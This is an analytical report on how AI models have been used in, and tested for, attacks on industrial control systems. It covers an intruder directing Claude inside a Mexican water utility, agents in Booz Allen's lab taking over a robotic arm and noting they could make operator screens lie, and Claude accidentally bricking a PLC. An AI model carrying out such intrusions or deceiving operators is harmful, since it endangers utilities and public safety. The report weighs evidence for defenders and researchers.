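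This was mostly an AI-assisted intrusion, because a person chose the victims and set the tasks. But Claude chose its own steps for part of it, including the step that mattered most for the plant. It is less clear whether the intruder approved the login attempts in advance. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the US water sector's information-sharing centre, describes the AI as having "recommended and executed" them, so a person could have approved them after the AI recommended them.

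### What was faster and what was new

Dragos found that Claude's methods were well documented in public sources and that its contribution was mostly to apply them quickly. Dragos estimated that Claude developed software in hours that would traditionally take days or weeks. When something failed, Claude revised the software and tried again. It also identified the plant-related server within hours of gaining access to the office network, a task Dragos would expect to take a person considerably longer.

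These comparisons come from the investigators' experience of other intrusions. Nobody has measured how long a person would have needed at the same utility without AI, so the exact time saved is unknown, but it is plausible that AI made the intrusion faster. Speed matters because defenders have often had a lot of time to detect intruders, even if they didn't use it. The intruders who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 had been in the electricity companies' networks for at least six months. A utility that checks its office network for intruders once a month might have caught them, but it would have had little chance of catching the Monterrey intruder before the first attempt on the plant.

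The intruder showed no meaningful understanding of industrial systems. Claude supplied the missing knowledge, and that part of the attack may be new. Dragos' *AI Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out that far more intruders attack office IT than OT. If those intruders learn from AI models that they have come across a plant, some will try to enter plants they would otherwise have passed by.

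AI made the intruder much more likely to discover the plant, but calling even this "newly possible" is slightly too strong. Anyone who noticed the server could have looked up its name and learned within minutes what it was for. However, someone after government records has little reason to look up an unfamiliar machine on a large network, while Claude could examine every machine it found.

Small utilities also have more reason to worry if an ordinary data thief can find a way to the pump controls by accident. Many have felt safe because they reasonably assumed that no foreign government would spend months attacking them.

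Everything that happened at Monterrey belongs to the first of Assante and Lee's two stages. Claude recognised a server, but there is no sign that it learned which pump fills which tank, or what would happen if a level were set wrongly. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that attackers "no longer need" specialised knowledge of industrial systems. The Monterrey case can't support a claim that broad, because it ended before the intruder needed to know how the water system worked.

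The break-in at the office probably could have happened without AI, since Gambit found that the intruder had compromised several of the campaign's victims by manual methods. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* puts Claude Code's share of the commands sent to government computers at about 75 percent. That share measures only activity. An AI agent that tries many things will issue many commands, most of which may achieve nothing, so one command typed by a person could have mattered more than hundreds of the agent's.

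Without AI, one person would have struggled to search nine organisations in under three months and make sense of what they found. The attempt on the plant is the part of the campaign most likely to have depended on AI, because the intruder had apparently not been looking for a plant.

### How good the Monterrey evidence is

Investigators can seldom show in detail how an intruder used AI, because they usually see only what reaches the victim and can't reliably tell from code who or what wrote it. With conversation logs, they can also see what the intruder asked for and what the model did in response.

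Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) contrasts the Mexican campaign with one that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group linked to China used Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic detected the earlier campaign only through its own monitoring and published none of the technical traces that would have let others check for it. Independent researchers disputed its account. The evidence for the Mexican campaign came from outside the AI companies, and two security firms examined it. Anthropic also investigated, and a spokesperson said that it had disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved, which at least partly confirms the evidence from a source with different records.

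The logs do not show who the intruder was, and Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks. Check Point Research describes the campaign as financially motivated crime, which fits the theft of so many records, but Dragos leaves the question open. The logs also can't show what the intruder already knew. Dragos infers that the intruder lacked industrial knowledge because none appears in the material, but someone who understood waterworks and left the work to Claude might have produced similar logs. The inference is still reasonable, since an intruder who knew about plants and wanted to reach one would probably have mentioned it.

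Both security firms also had a commercial interest in their findings. Gambit announced $61 million in funding around the time it published its findings. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, and it concluded that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that plants also need to detect intruders. That may well be right, but at Monterrey an ordinary preventive measure, a login, kept the intruder out.

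### The August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers

The second case has much stronger official backing but far fewer published details. On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the EPA issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which warns that attackers were studying Siemens PLCs in the United States and developing the means to attack them. The attackers, whom the agencies did not name, were looking for controllers that were exposed to the internet and ran outdated software or had poor protection, which is true of much legacy equipment.

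According to the agencies, the attackers used AI to write attack software. The attackers gave it public information about the controllers, used it to produce working programs and improved them quickly. The agencies called this "an evolution in threat actor capabilities" that dramatically reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs. They also said AI helps attackers adapt to defensive measures.

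The August advisory describes AI helping people to prepare their tools. They could have done this without an AI agent, by asking a chatbot for code, running it and returning with the error message. The agencies do not claim that AI selected a plant or operated a controller by itself. At Monterrey, by contrast, Claude ran commands inside the victim's network and chose some of its own targets.

The most targeted sectors were critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The agencies thought defence manufacturers could also be targets, because they use the same controllers. The list is so broad that it may reflect where Siemens equipment is installed more than an interest in any particular sector.

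The models the agencies listed as targets span several generations and include safety controllers, which is worrying after the Triton attack. But the agencies did not report that anyone had disabled a safety system.

The agencies judged that the activity was "likely intended as persistent reconnaissance", to develop capabilities and prepare to disrupt critical infrastructure. They were more definite that it included reading data from controllers and writing data to them. Writing data goes beyond reconnaissance, but the agencies treated disruptive changes as a possible later step and described no plant where the activity had made a process go wrong.

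If that judgement is correct, the attackers had begun the second of Assante and Lee's stages. Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, that there was cause for alarm. He said a lack of expertise used to hold attackers back, but now only time does, and they need less and less of it. He called the activity the first half of an operation to cause physical effects, and said the second half would take little effort once the first was done.

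Proctor is probably right about attacks that simply stop equipment, since an attacker with write access to a pump's controller doesn't need much more. But the intruders' mistakes in the Triton and 2016 Kyiv attacks suggest that an attacker needs more than write access to produce a carefully chosen effect.

### Siemens's reply

A Siemens spokesperson gave Cybersecurity Dive a calmer account: "We have not identified increased attack levels or unknown vulnerabilities" in the company's industrial products. The claim about vulnerabilities is consistent with what the agencies had written, which concerned known vulnerabilities and poor configuration. Two days after the advisory, Siemens told a trade magazine by email that attackers were using new techniques against equipment that owners had misconfigured or were running insecurely. Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated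 code to crack Siemens PLCs* adds that a spokesman confirmed the "new techniques" included, at least in part, the recent attacks with AI-generated code. Siemens therefore accepted that AI was involved, although it may have been relying on the agencies for that information.

The first half is harder to reconcile with the advisory. The agencies wrote, "This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat." Siemens called it a "potential active threat" in a security bulletin, though it also said that threats to industrial systems in general had intensified. Jon Braley, who directs threat intelligence at the industry information-sharing centres for IT and for food and agriculture, told Cybersecurity Dive that members had not reported any specific attacks.

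At least two things could explain the difference. First, Siemens and the information-sharing centres depend heavily on reports from plant owners, who may not notice an intruder that only reads a PLC's data, because the pump keeps running. The agencies also warned that owners may not realise their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor may have arranged the remote access. Second, intelligence agencies can sometimes watch the attackers directly, and would then see preparations that no victim had noticed.

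The other explanation is that there was little activity. The advisory does not count victims or attempts, and a few people testing software on a handful of exposed controllers would justify most of its wording. Attackers who are preparing would not necessarily increase the number of attacks Siemens sees, so both accounts could be accurate. Each side also had reasons for its emphasis. A manufacturer would rather discuss its customers' settings than its products, and the agencies were writing only weeks after the attacks on water utilities, when a late warning would have looked much worse than an unnecessary one.

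The larger gap is that the agencies did not explain how they knew that AI had written the software. They may have recovered it with traces of its origin, received information from an AI company or learned of it through espionage. Any of these could be good evidence, and five agencies would be unlikely to publicly endorse a guess. But they could all be relying on one source, and nobody outside the agencies can check the evidence as Dragos checked Gambit's material.

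The attackers also probably did not need AI. The agencies said that the information about the controllers was public and the weaknesses were known. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) points out that the group that had been disrupting American PLCs since March did not have to exploit a flaw. A competent programmer could have prepared for attacks on Siemens controllers without a language model. AI lets less competent people do this preparation and helps everyone do it sooner. The agencies gave no figures for either effect, so "dramatically" remains their judgement.

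It was unclear in August whether the people behind this activity had also carried out the July attacks on water utilities. If they had, AI may have been helping a group that was already disrupting plants. If they were newcomers, the advisory would be better evidence that AI is enabling attacks by people who previously lacked the skill.

### Has AI disrupted a plant on its own?

When Dragos published its Monterrey findings on 6 May 2026, it also tried to calm what it called "fear and hype" about AI agents compromising and disrupting infrastructure by themselves. It said its investigations had not found this level of capability in use against industrial systems, and concluded that the AI models of the time gave attackers no new capabilities specific to those systems. The next day, WaterISAC similarly described AI-enabled attacks as "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated" but already able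 to exploit common weaknesses faster.

Dragos investigates many industrial intrusions, so its failure to find a case is meaningful, though it can't rule one out. The assessment also covers only attacks using the models available in early 2026, and much stronger ones have come out since. As of early December 2026, however, no public report appears to describe an AI agent disrupting a plant on its own.

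The most destructive recent attack on industrial controllers has no established link to AI. On 11 and 12 October 2026, someone changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports fires, damaged equipment and food losses estimated in the tens of millions of euros. In November, France attributed the attack to a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

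IntelFusions summarised research by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future into CyberAv3ngers, the Iranian group that compromised American controllers in 2023. Recorded Future thought the group probably belonged to the unit France named, but had not independently connected the group's servers to the French attack.

Recorded Future found signs that CyberAv3ngers' use of AI had become more organised. In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to the group, whose members had used ChatGPT to research controllers and get help with code. Two years later, Recorded Future found that computers the group probably used had a system for reaching several AI models through one interface, along with chat applications for Persian speakers. Some of the group's servers also communicated with servers that host Claude. Recorded Future believes AI shortens the slow parts of a campaign, such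 as finding vulnerable types of device.

This shows that the group had access to AI, but not how the group used it. Recorded Future stressed that it had not confirmed any specific misuse of Claude, and an organisation can run a chat application for translation or office work. Given what the members had asked ChatGPT two years earlier, they were probably using AI for attacks as well. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that researchers have found evidence of Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure. The public evidence of preparation is stronger than the evidence of results.

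Cases from Switzerland come much closer to autonomy than what the US agencies had described in August. On 24 November 2026, the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported the country's first confirmed attacks involving AI agents, with operators of critical infrastructure among the victims. NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* describes agents that look for weaknesses, evaluate the results, and plan and carry out the next steps themselves. However, the NCSC did not publish logs that would show how much people had intervened.

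The NCSC first reported that the attackers had compromised the victims' IT systems in every case it knew of. The count had changed two days later. *Switzerland reports five cyberattacks involving AI agents* (The News International, 2026) lists five attacks, about four of them successful, and cites the Swiss broadcaster SRF for the affected sectors, which included electricity, water and telecommunications. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that three of the five targeted infrastructure operators and that two succeeded. The figures are consistent if those two successes were against infrastructure operators and the other two were against other organisations.

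These attacks, like the one at Monterrey, seem to have reached office IT systems but not industrial equipment such as an electricity company's substations, since the NCSC mentioned no compromised controllers and no interruption to power or water. However, AI agents apparently carried out these break-ins themselves, whereas the Monterrey intruder got in first and then used Claude.

Such agents are becoming easier to obtain. Recorded Future counted 1,506 servers running one freely available attack agent on 21 October and 2,978 on 19 November. Between those dates, the FBI warned that criminals were using it. Records from one server showed that the agent had issued about 7,000 commands. The server counts don't measure attacks, though, and security testers use the same kind of software to examine networks with the owner's permission. Only about one server in six stayed online for the full 30 days,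 which could mean short attacks, short tests or people trying the software once out of curiosity.

The NCSC expects more successful attacks, mainly because agents find and exploit familiar weaknesses, such as guessable passwords and software flaws that already have a fix, faster than people do. Constantin's article quotes the Swiss cyber chief as saying that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. Owners can usually correct such flaws on an office network within days. On the plant network, however, many controllers accept commands from anyone who can reach them, so an agent that got that far would not need to find a flaw.

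## What have AI agents done to industrial systems in controlled tests?

No public report of a real intrusion shows what an AI agent does once it reaches a plant's controllers. Researchers have tested agents on cyber ranges, which are isolated networks for practising attacks, and on single controllers in a laboratory. In tests published between April and October 2026, agents completed a simulated attack on an industrial system, moved a real robotic arm and planned attacks on water treatment software. How far these results apply to a working plant depends on where the agent started, how much help it had and whether it faced active defences.

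### Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built two cyber ranges, which its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network, and "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AI models have had more difficulty with the industrial attack, even though it has fewer steps.

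The agent starts inside the network, so it skips the break-in that a real intruder would have to begin with. AISI tells it to attack and then lets it work alone. The networks are small, with no staff watching them and no defensive software, and the agent is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm elsewhere. An attempt succeeds only if the agent completes the whole attack. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per attempt.

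Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI tested an early version. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete the office range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours for the same attack. The model could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the IT part of that range, before the industrial part had really tested it, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking OT. The failure is still mildly good news for plant owners, because an agent that can't get through the office network can't reach the industrial equipment to damage it.

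In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) had become the first to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also completed the office range in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier checkpoint. AISI pointed out that ability can improve greatly without a new model release, so even a test of a named model can be out of date within weeks.

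Three successes in ten suggest a success rate of 30 percent, but ten attempts are too few to measure it well. The 95 percent Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty for small samples. For an observed rate p in n attempts, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent. A model that succeeds one time in nine and a model that succeeds three times in five could both plausibly have produced AISI's result.

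The improvement between the two checkpoints is uncertain for the same reason. Suppose the earlier checkpoint had also made ten attempts at Cooling Tower, as it did on the office range, and failed every time. If the two were equally capable, all three successes would still come from the later one about one time in ten. The later checkpoint also did better on the office range, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Whatever the true success rate, three complete runs show that the model could complete Cooling Tower under these conditions.

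Even the low end of the interval should not reassure a utility very much. An intruder whose agent succeeds in 11 percent of attempts has roughly a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. At 30 percent, the chance is 97 percent. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that nobody reacts to the failures. The second assumption holds in Cooling Tower because nobody is monitoring it. In a monitored plant, the first failed attempt might reveal the intruder, and an agent that fails 70 percent of the time would then be much less useful.

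Agents also make more progress when given more computing power. AISI's paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found that performance rose "log-linearly" with the computing used during an attempt, meaning that each tenfold increase added about the same amount of progress. The researchers saw no levelling off. An intruder with a larger budget could therefore get further with the same model, although each further gain would cost ten times as much as the last.

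### A robotic arm in Virginia

AISI's ranges are simulations. At its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, built a test system closer to a real factory and had several leading AI models attack it. The system included hundreds of office and industrial devices, among them real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm (Pogorelec, 2026, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*). Booz Allen isolated the laboratory from outside networks and arranged the devices in layered zones, as in a working plant.

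The models received only the boundaries of the networks, with no code, engineering documents or advice about industrial systems. They needed a person's approval before doing anything physical, presumably to protect people and equipment rather than to help with the attack. The test therefore did not measure what a model would do to a machine without that check.

Booz Allen set eight objectives, and the models achieved all of them. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control and moved it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the perimeter to acting inside the control zone. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) gives the same time.

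The intruders who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 took months, but they were inside three real companies and had good reason to move slowly and stay hidden, so the comparison is not quite fair. The agent's 16-minute time also excludes any time needed to breach the perimeter, and it comes from one run, which may have been the fastest. Still, if an agent can cross a plant's internal boundaries in anything like that time, a utility whose only security specialist is asleep or at another site will not stop it by hand.

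"Eight out of eight" counts the objectives reached, so it isn't a success rate like AISI's 3 in 10. An objective reached on the fifth try would count the same as one reached on the first.

Unlike AISI, Booz Allen included defences. According to Pogorelec, firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often changed methods or found another route. The equipment itself also blocked some commands. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The second result is encouraging for owners of old plants, because a setting that staff can change only at the machine gives the kind of protection that the physical key could have given in the Triton case.

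The models recovered well from their own mistakes. One changed the wrong copy of an operator screen, saw that the displays had not changed, worked out why, and then took over the control room screens. The same model found that one SCADA server had open connections to fourteen devices, including every PLC the model had identified. It noted that it could send the controllers real commands and at the same time "make the operator screens lie".

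Stuxnet deceived operators at Natanz with false readings, so the suggestion that an AI model could do the same is worrying, but taking over a control room's screens doesn't show that it can. Operators would easily notice an attacker's display covering their screens. To deceive them for hours, an intruder would have to show believable readings for that process, which change as operators expect when they open a valve or start a pump. A model that understands the process might manage this.

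The fourteen devices may matter more to defenders. A SCADA server needs connections to the controllers, so an intruder who takes over the server can use those connections too. The boundaries between the devices then offer little protection.

The models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, and Pogorelec notes that a skilled engineer could have done the same. But the models were faster, combining in one run research, programming and troubleshooting that used to take several specialists days. Dragos similarly found that Claude applied familiar methods quickly at Monterrey.

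This also means the result depends partly on how Booz Allen configured its laboratory. Default passwords are realistic, since attackers found them on some of the controllers they reached in July. But a plant that had changed its passwords would have been a harder target, and the test can't show how much harder.

### Plans that nobody carried out

Frenos, the industrial security company whose chief executive commented on the August warning about Siemens controllers, tested how well AI models could plan attacks, without requiring them to carry one out on a real or simulated plant. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and had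 to work out the steps to a given objective.

Three of the ten models succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also classed as frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. Among open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, the best American one succeeded in 5.2 percent of attempts and the best foreign one in 36.2 percent.

With this many attempts, Frenos measured its result far more precisely than AISI measured its result for Cooling Tower, but Frenos's test was much further from an attack. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, and the Wilson interval for a 90 percent success rate runs from about 86 to 93 percent. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because plans for similar targets aren't fully independent.

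Some frontier models did worse than a model anyone can download, which is odd. Refusals could explain part of this, since developers train many commercial models to decline to help with attacks, and users can often remove such restrictions from open-weight models. But if so, the American open-weight model should have scored higher than 5.2 percent. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or check whether refusals affected the results.

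The 36.2 percent matters more than its rank suggests because an intruder can run an open-weight model on their own computer, where nobody can ban them and the developer can't see what they ask. Anthropic, by contrast, banned the accounts involved in the Mexican campaign when it learned about the campaign. If open-weight models catch up with the three best models in the test, as they usually have with other abilities, AI companies will have less control over who gets this kind of help.

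A good plan would save an intruder substantial work in Assante and Lee's second stage. However, Frenos supplied the information about the target, which an intruder normally has to steal or work out. The group that copied control programs from American plants was doing this.

Plans also fail on real equipment, as the groups behind Triton and the 2016 attack on Kyiv discovered. A model's plan for overfilling the water tank may be convincing but based on a height of four metres when the tank is five metres tall, or it may not account for the switch near the rim. A person marking the plan could also miss the switch unless the test description included it.

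### One controller, with help

Forescout, another security company, ran a much narrower test on a single device. Its researchers had already written an attack on one model of PLC, and they asked Claude to adapt it to a closely related model in a test environment. Cybersecurity Dive reported the outcome on 1 September 2026.

The first version of Claude the researchers used could crash the controller but could not produce a working attack. A stronger version succeeded, after eight hours in total. The researchers repeatedly had to steer Claude away from false leads and dead ends. Daniel dos Santos, who leads research at Forescout's Vedere Labs, said it needed help "to focus on what to exploit and how". After solving the last problem, Claude produced two working versions of the attack in 12 minutes.

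Then Claude tried to improve on its success and permanently disabled the controller by accident.

Eight hours is a short time for this kind of work, and the result suggests that AI lowers the barrier for an attacker who already knows a fair amount. But Claude started with a working attack on a similar device and had help from the experts who had written it. Someone without their knowledge might have spent a week on the first false lead. Forescout concluded that significant hurdles remain before an AI could do this without human guidance.

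The ruined controller matters as much as the working attack. In a laboratory, it means buying a new PLC. In a waterworks, it could stop a pump until someone finds a replacement for equipment that the manufacturer no longer sells. An agent this clumsy is poorly suited to an intruder who wants quiet, lasting access, but adequate for one who only wants to cause damage. Sabin likewise warns that even a failed attack could disrupt a plant, so the success rate of attacks on old equipment doesn't measure how often they do harm.

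### How close is a laboratory to a plant?

The table sets out the conditions of the four tests.

| Test | Starting point | Human help | Defences | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Cooling Tower (May 2026) | Inside the network | None during an attempt | None | Completing the whole simulated attack | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Booz Allen (October 2026) | Network boundaries only | Approval before physical actions | Firewalls, segmentation, security software | Reaching eight objectives | All eight |
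| Frenos (October 2026) | Information about the target | A simple set-up to guide the models | None to overcome | A complete attack plan | About 90% for the best three models |
| Forescout (September 2026) | An existing attack on a similar controller | Repeated expert guidance | No guarded plant around the controller | A working attack on the new controller | Achieved in eight hours, device later disabled |

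AISI says that its ranges are easier to attack than many real networks, and that it can't tell from them whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It plans to add monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack. Until then, the results apply most directly to networks that nobody is defending.

An undefended test range is a poor model of a refinery, but it closely resembles many small waterworks, including some of those that attackers reached in July 2026. It might even be harder to attack than a pump house with a cellular modem, because on the range the agent has to cross an office network first.

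Monitoring would presumably help most against agents that act conspicuously, but it is uncertain how conspicuous they have to be. Paul Shaver of Armadin, a cybersecurity company, told Sabin that agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily triggering alerts. In Booz Allen's laboratory, the security software did flag some of what the models were doing. Both can be true, because reading data that an office computer is allowed to read looks more normal than trying to stop a controller.

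The larger gap between these tests and a destructive attack is knowledge of the physical process. Industrial robots move all day in normal use, so moving a robotic arm shows that a model can control it, but not that the model can work out which movement would break the arm, spoil a batch of products without anyone noticing or hurt a worker.

*PLCBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents on real PLCs, connects the controller to a simulated process ("hardware in the loop") to show how an agent's commands affect the process, as well as whether the controller accepts them. The paper points out that an accepted command may change something that doesn't matter to the process, the controller's own program may overwrite it, or its effect may be too weak to last.

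Suppose an agent switches on the water tank's pump when the tank is full. The PLC scans its inputs a few milliseconds later, finds the water above four metres and switches the pump off again. To overfill the tank, the agent would have to change the limit or the program, keep the change in place until the tank was full, and get past the switch near the rim. A test that counts accepted commands would record the first command as a success, even though the tank's owner would not have noticed anything.

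Real attacks support the distinction. Help Net Security summarised about forty attacks on industrial organisations that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had collected for the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary intrusions into office systems. In the few that reached machinery, the outcome depended on whether the intruder understood the machinery well enough to break it. One intruder, who apparently did, destroyed the compressors of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system.

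These four tests don't show whether AI agents have that understanding, which is probably the most important question they leave open. Booz Allen offers a little evidence that they have some, because one model recognised without being told that a protective relay, a device that cuts the power when it detects an electrical fault, was critical to safety. But textbooks explain what a relay is for, and language models are trained on textbooks. Predicting what a particular plant will do without the relay requires knowing how that plant was built and what its owners have changed since.

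Some of the testers also sell protection against the threat they measured. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the company's industrial security services and the same Chantilly laboratory. Frenos and Forescout also sell security products. Alias Robotics reported that its own product, an AI agent, came sixth in a 2025 industrial hacking competition run by Dragos. A company in this position can make an agent look more capable without inventing results, by choosing easy objectives, publishing the fastest run or stopping testing after a good result.

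The testers' commercial interest is a reason to want more detail from such tests, especially the number of failed attempts, but not to dismiss them. Forescout's account is the most convincing of the commercial ones, partly because it includes the failures, the help the agent received and the ruined controller, which don't help to advertise the company. AISI has nothing to sell, and its result is broadly consistent with Booz Allen's.

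### Could the tests understate what agents can do?

Most of the objections so far suggest that the tests overstate the danger agents would pose in a guarded plant. The people who run the tests often worry, with good evidence, that the tests understate it.

A language model needs software around it, called a harness or scaffold, which gives it tools, tracks its progress and returns the results of its actions. Harry Thomas, Frenos's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Sabin that his researchers had used a fairly simple harness, and that the models might have done better with a stronger one. This seems right, particularly for a planning test. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory recovered from errors because they received results showing that something had not worked, but a model that writes a plan without trying it gets no such feedback.

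An earlier Booz Allen test shows that a harness can have a large effect. The company had 18 American and Chinese models try to break into a network with no industrial part. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos finished, until a cheap harness closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) therefore argues that testing models in isolation substantially understates the risk. If so, Frenos's wide spread of scores may reflect its harness as much as the models, and the weaker models could improve quickly without new training.

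Token budgets have a similar effect. AISI also runs a set of shorter hacking tasks, each limited to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. It says this limit understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI expects that more tokens would improve results even on the cyber ranges, where the budget is forty times larger.

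Models also improve between a test and its publication. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate in November 2025 had been eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. The trend is based on office-type tasks in which an agent looks for weaknesses in software, so it may not carry over to controllers. But in many plants an agent has to get through the office network first, and the early Mythos Preview failed at that stage.

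Better harnesses and budgets have improved results only up to a point so far. In Booz Allen's earlier test, nine leading models all scored zero on a real software flaw they had not seen before, according to Constantin. They combined known methods well but were bad at finding new ones. This weakness would protect a modern, well-maintained system more than a legacy one, where known methods are often enough.

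Finally, three of the four tests measured what AI models could do largely by themselves, whereas most intruders who use AI direct it. A person can notice when an agent is making no progress and tell it to try something else, as Forescout's researchers did. They were experts on the controller, and few criminals are. But the early Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower, where a hint from someone who knew only office networks might have been enough, and far more intruders understand office networks than PLCs.

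## What jobs do AI agents do inside a plant, and how can they fail on their own?

The AI models in those tests had to find a route to the controllers. An agent that the operator installs is already connected, so its mistakes can do damage even without an intruder. The amount of damage depends mainly on whether the agent reads data, recommends actions or writes commands.

### Reading documents and drafting programs

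The simplest job is finding documents. Staff at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California, have an AI tool that searches millions of pages of technical reports and regulations. Pacific Gas and Electric, which runs the station, called it the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant, according to The Markup (2025). The tool only reads documents and does not run the reactor, so it sits at the office end of the Purdue model, though people use what it finds to operate and maintain the plant.

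Predictive maintenance usually sits at level 3 because it needs the historian's data. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails and hopes to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. The risk they name is replacing equipment too early, which wastes money but hurts nobody. A missed warning seems at least as serious, particularly if staff have stopped inspecting the equipment themselves.

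Some vendors are building more general connections. Inductive Automation, which makes SCADA software, has developed a module that lets AI agents use plant data, databases, configuration management and design tools. The company described it as a proof of concept and planned to release it in 2026. In February, paul-griffith (2026) announced an "early access" preview in a thread on the company's forum, *Anyone testing ChatGPT ability to rewrite JSON to create content?* Plant owners can define their own tools for the agent, so one plant might let it read tank levels while another lets it change them.

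Other agents draft controller programs. Siemens sells one that works with the programming software for its PLCs. It writes code, lays out operator screens, configures devices and checks its own work. The agent produces drafts at level 3, and an engineer reviews them and decides whether to use them. Siemens piloted it with more than 100 companies in 19 countries. It went on general sale on 20 April 2026, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Takes AI for the Physical World to the Next Level* (2026). In June, Siemens added the ability to generate a whole project from a plain-language description.

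Siemens reports that the agent works two to five times faster than people working by hand. At the launch, the company also promised "up to" 80 percent higher quality and 50 percent greater efficiency. By the summer, it was promising 80 percent higher quality and "up to" 50 percent greater efficiency. Siemens did not explain how it had measured quality, so the quality and efficiency figures are best treated as advertising.

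The company also says the agent is useful on legacy or undocumented systems. This would appeal to the owner of an old plant where nobody remembers why a program contains a certain line. But an engineer who doesn't understand the old program would also have trouble noticing a mistake in the new one.

### Advising operators and adjusting valves

In September 2026, ControlRooms launched a system of four agents for chemical and energy plants. The agents monitor thousands of instruments, look for departures from the plant's normal pattern and help staff find the cause, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. The system acts as an adviser, reading data and making recommendations.

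Honeywell (2026) describes a control room system that makes both recommendations and automated decisions. Honeywell demonstrated it at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter of 2026. Honeywell described this as bringing autonomous control rooms "into production", but Borouge called the project a proof of concept and planned further demonstrations before deciding how widely to use it. Owners would need to know which decisions the system can make without an operator's consent, but the announcement doesn't specify them.

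Some AI agents already adjust equipment by themselves. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several agents directly control a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025), which built them, reports that the unit uses 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5 percent less electricity, and needs far fewer manual interventions. These were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

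Japanese plants have used such systems for longer. The chemical company ENEOS Materials formally adopted the same kind of AI in 2023, after it had controlled a distillation column for almost a year, according to Yokogawa (2023). A different system has controlled a crude oil distillation unit at the oil company ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery since January 2024. Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024) reports that it monitors 24 key operating factors and adjusts 13 valves at once. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports 930 sensors and describes the system as more economical, stable and efficient than manual operation.

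The systems Yokogawa calls agents use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score, rather than language models. Such a controller reads sensors and sets valve positions. It can choose a bad valve position, but it can't search a manual, write a program or contact another machine. Its good record is therefore little evidence of how a language model would behave with the same write access.

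The table places these systems on the Purdue levels. Vendors seldom state a level, so the placement is based on what each system has to connect to.

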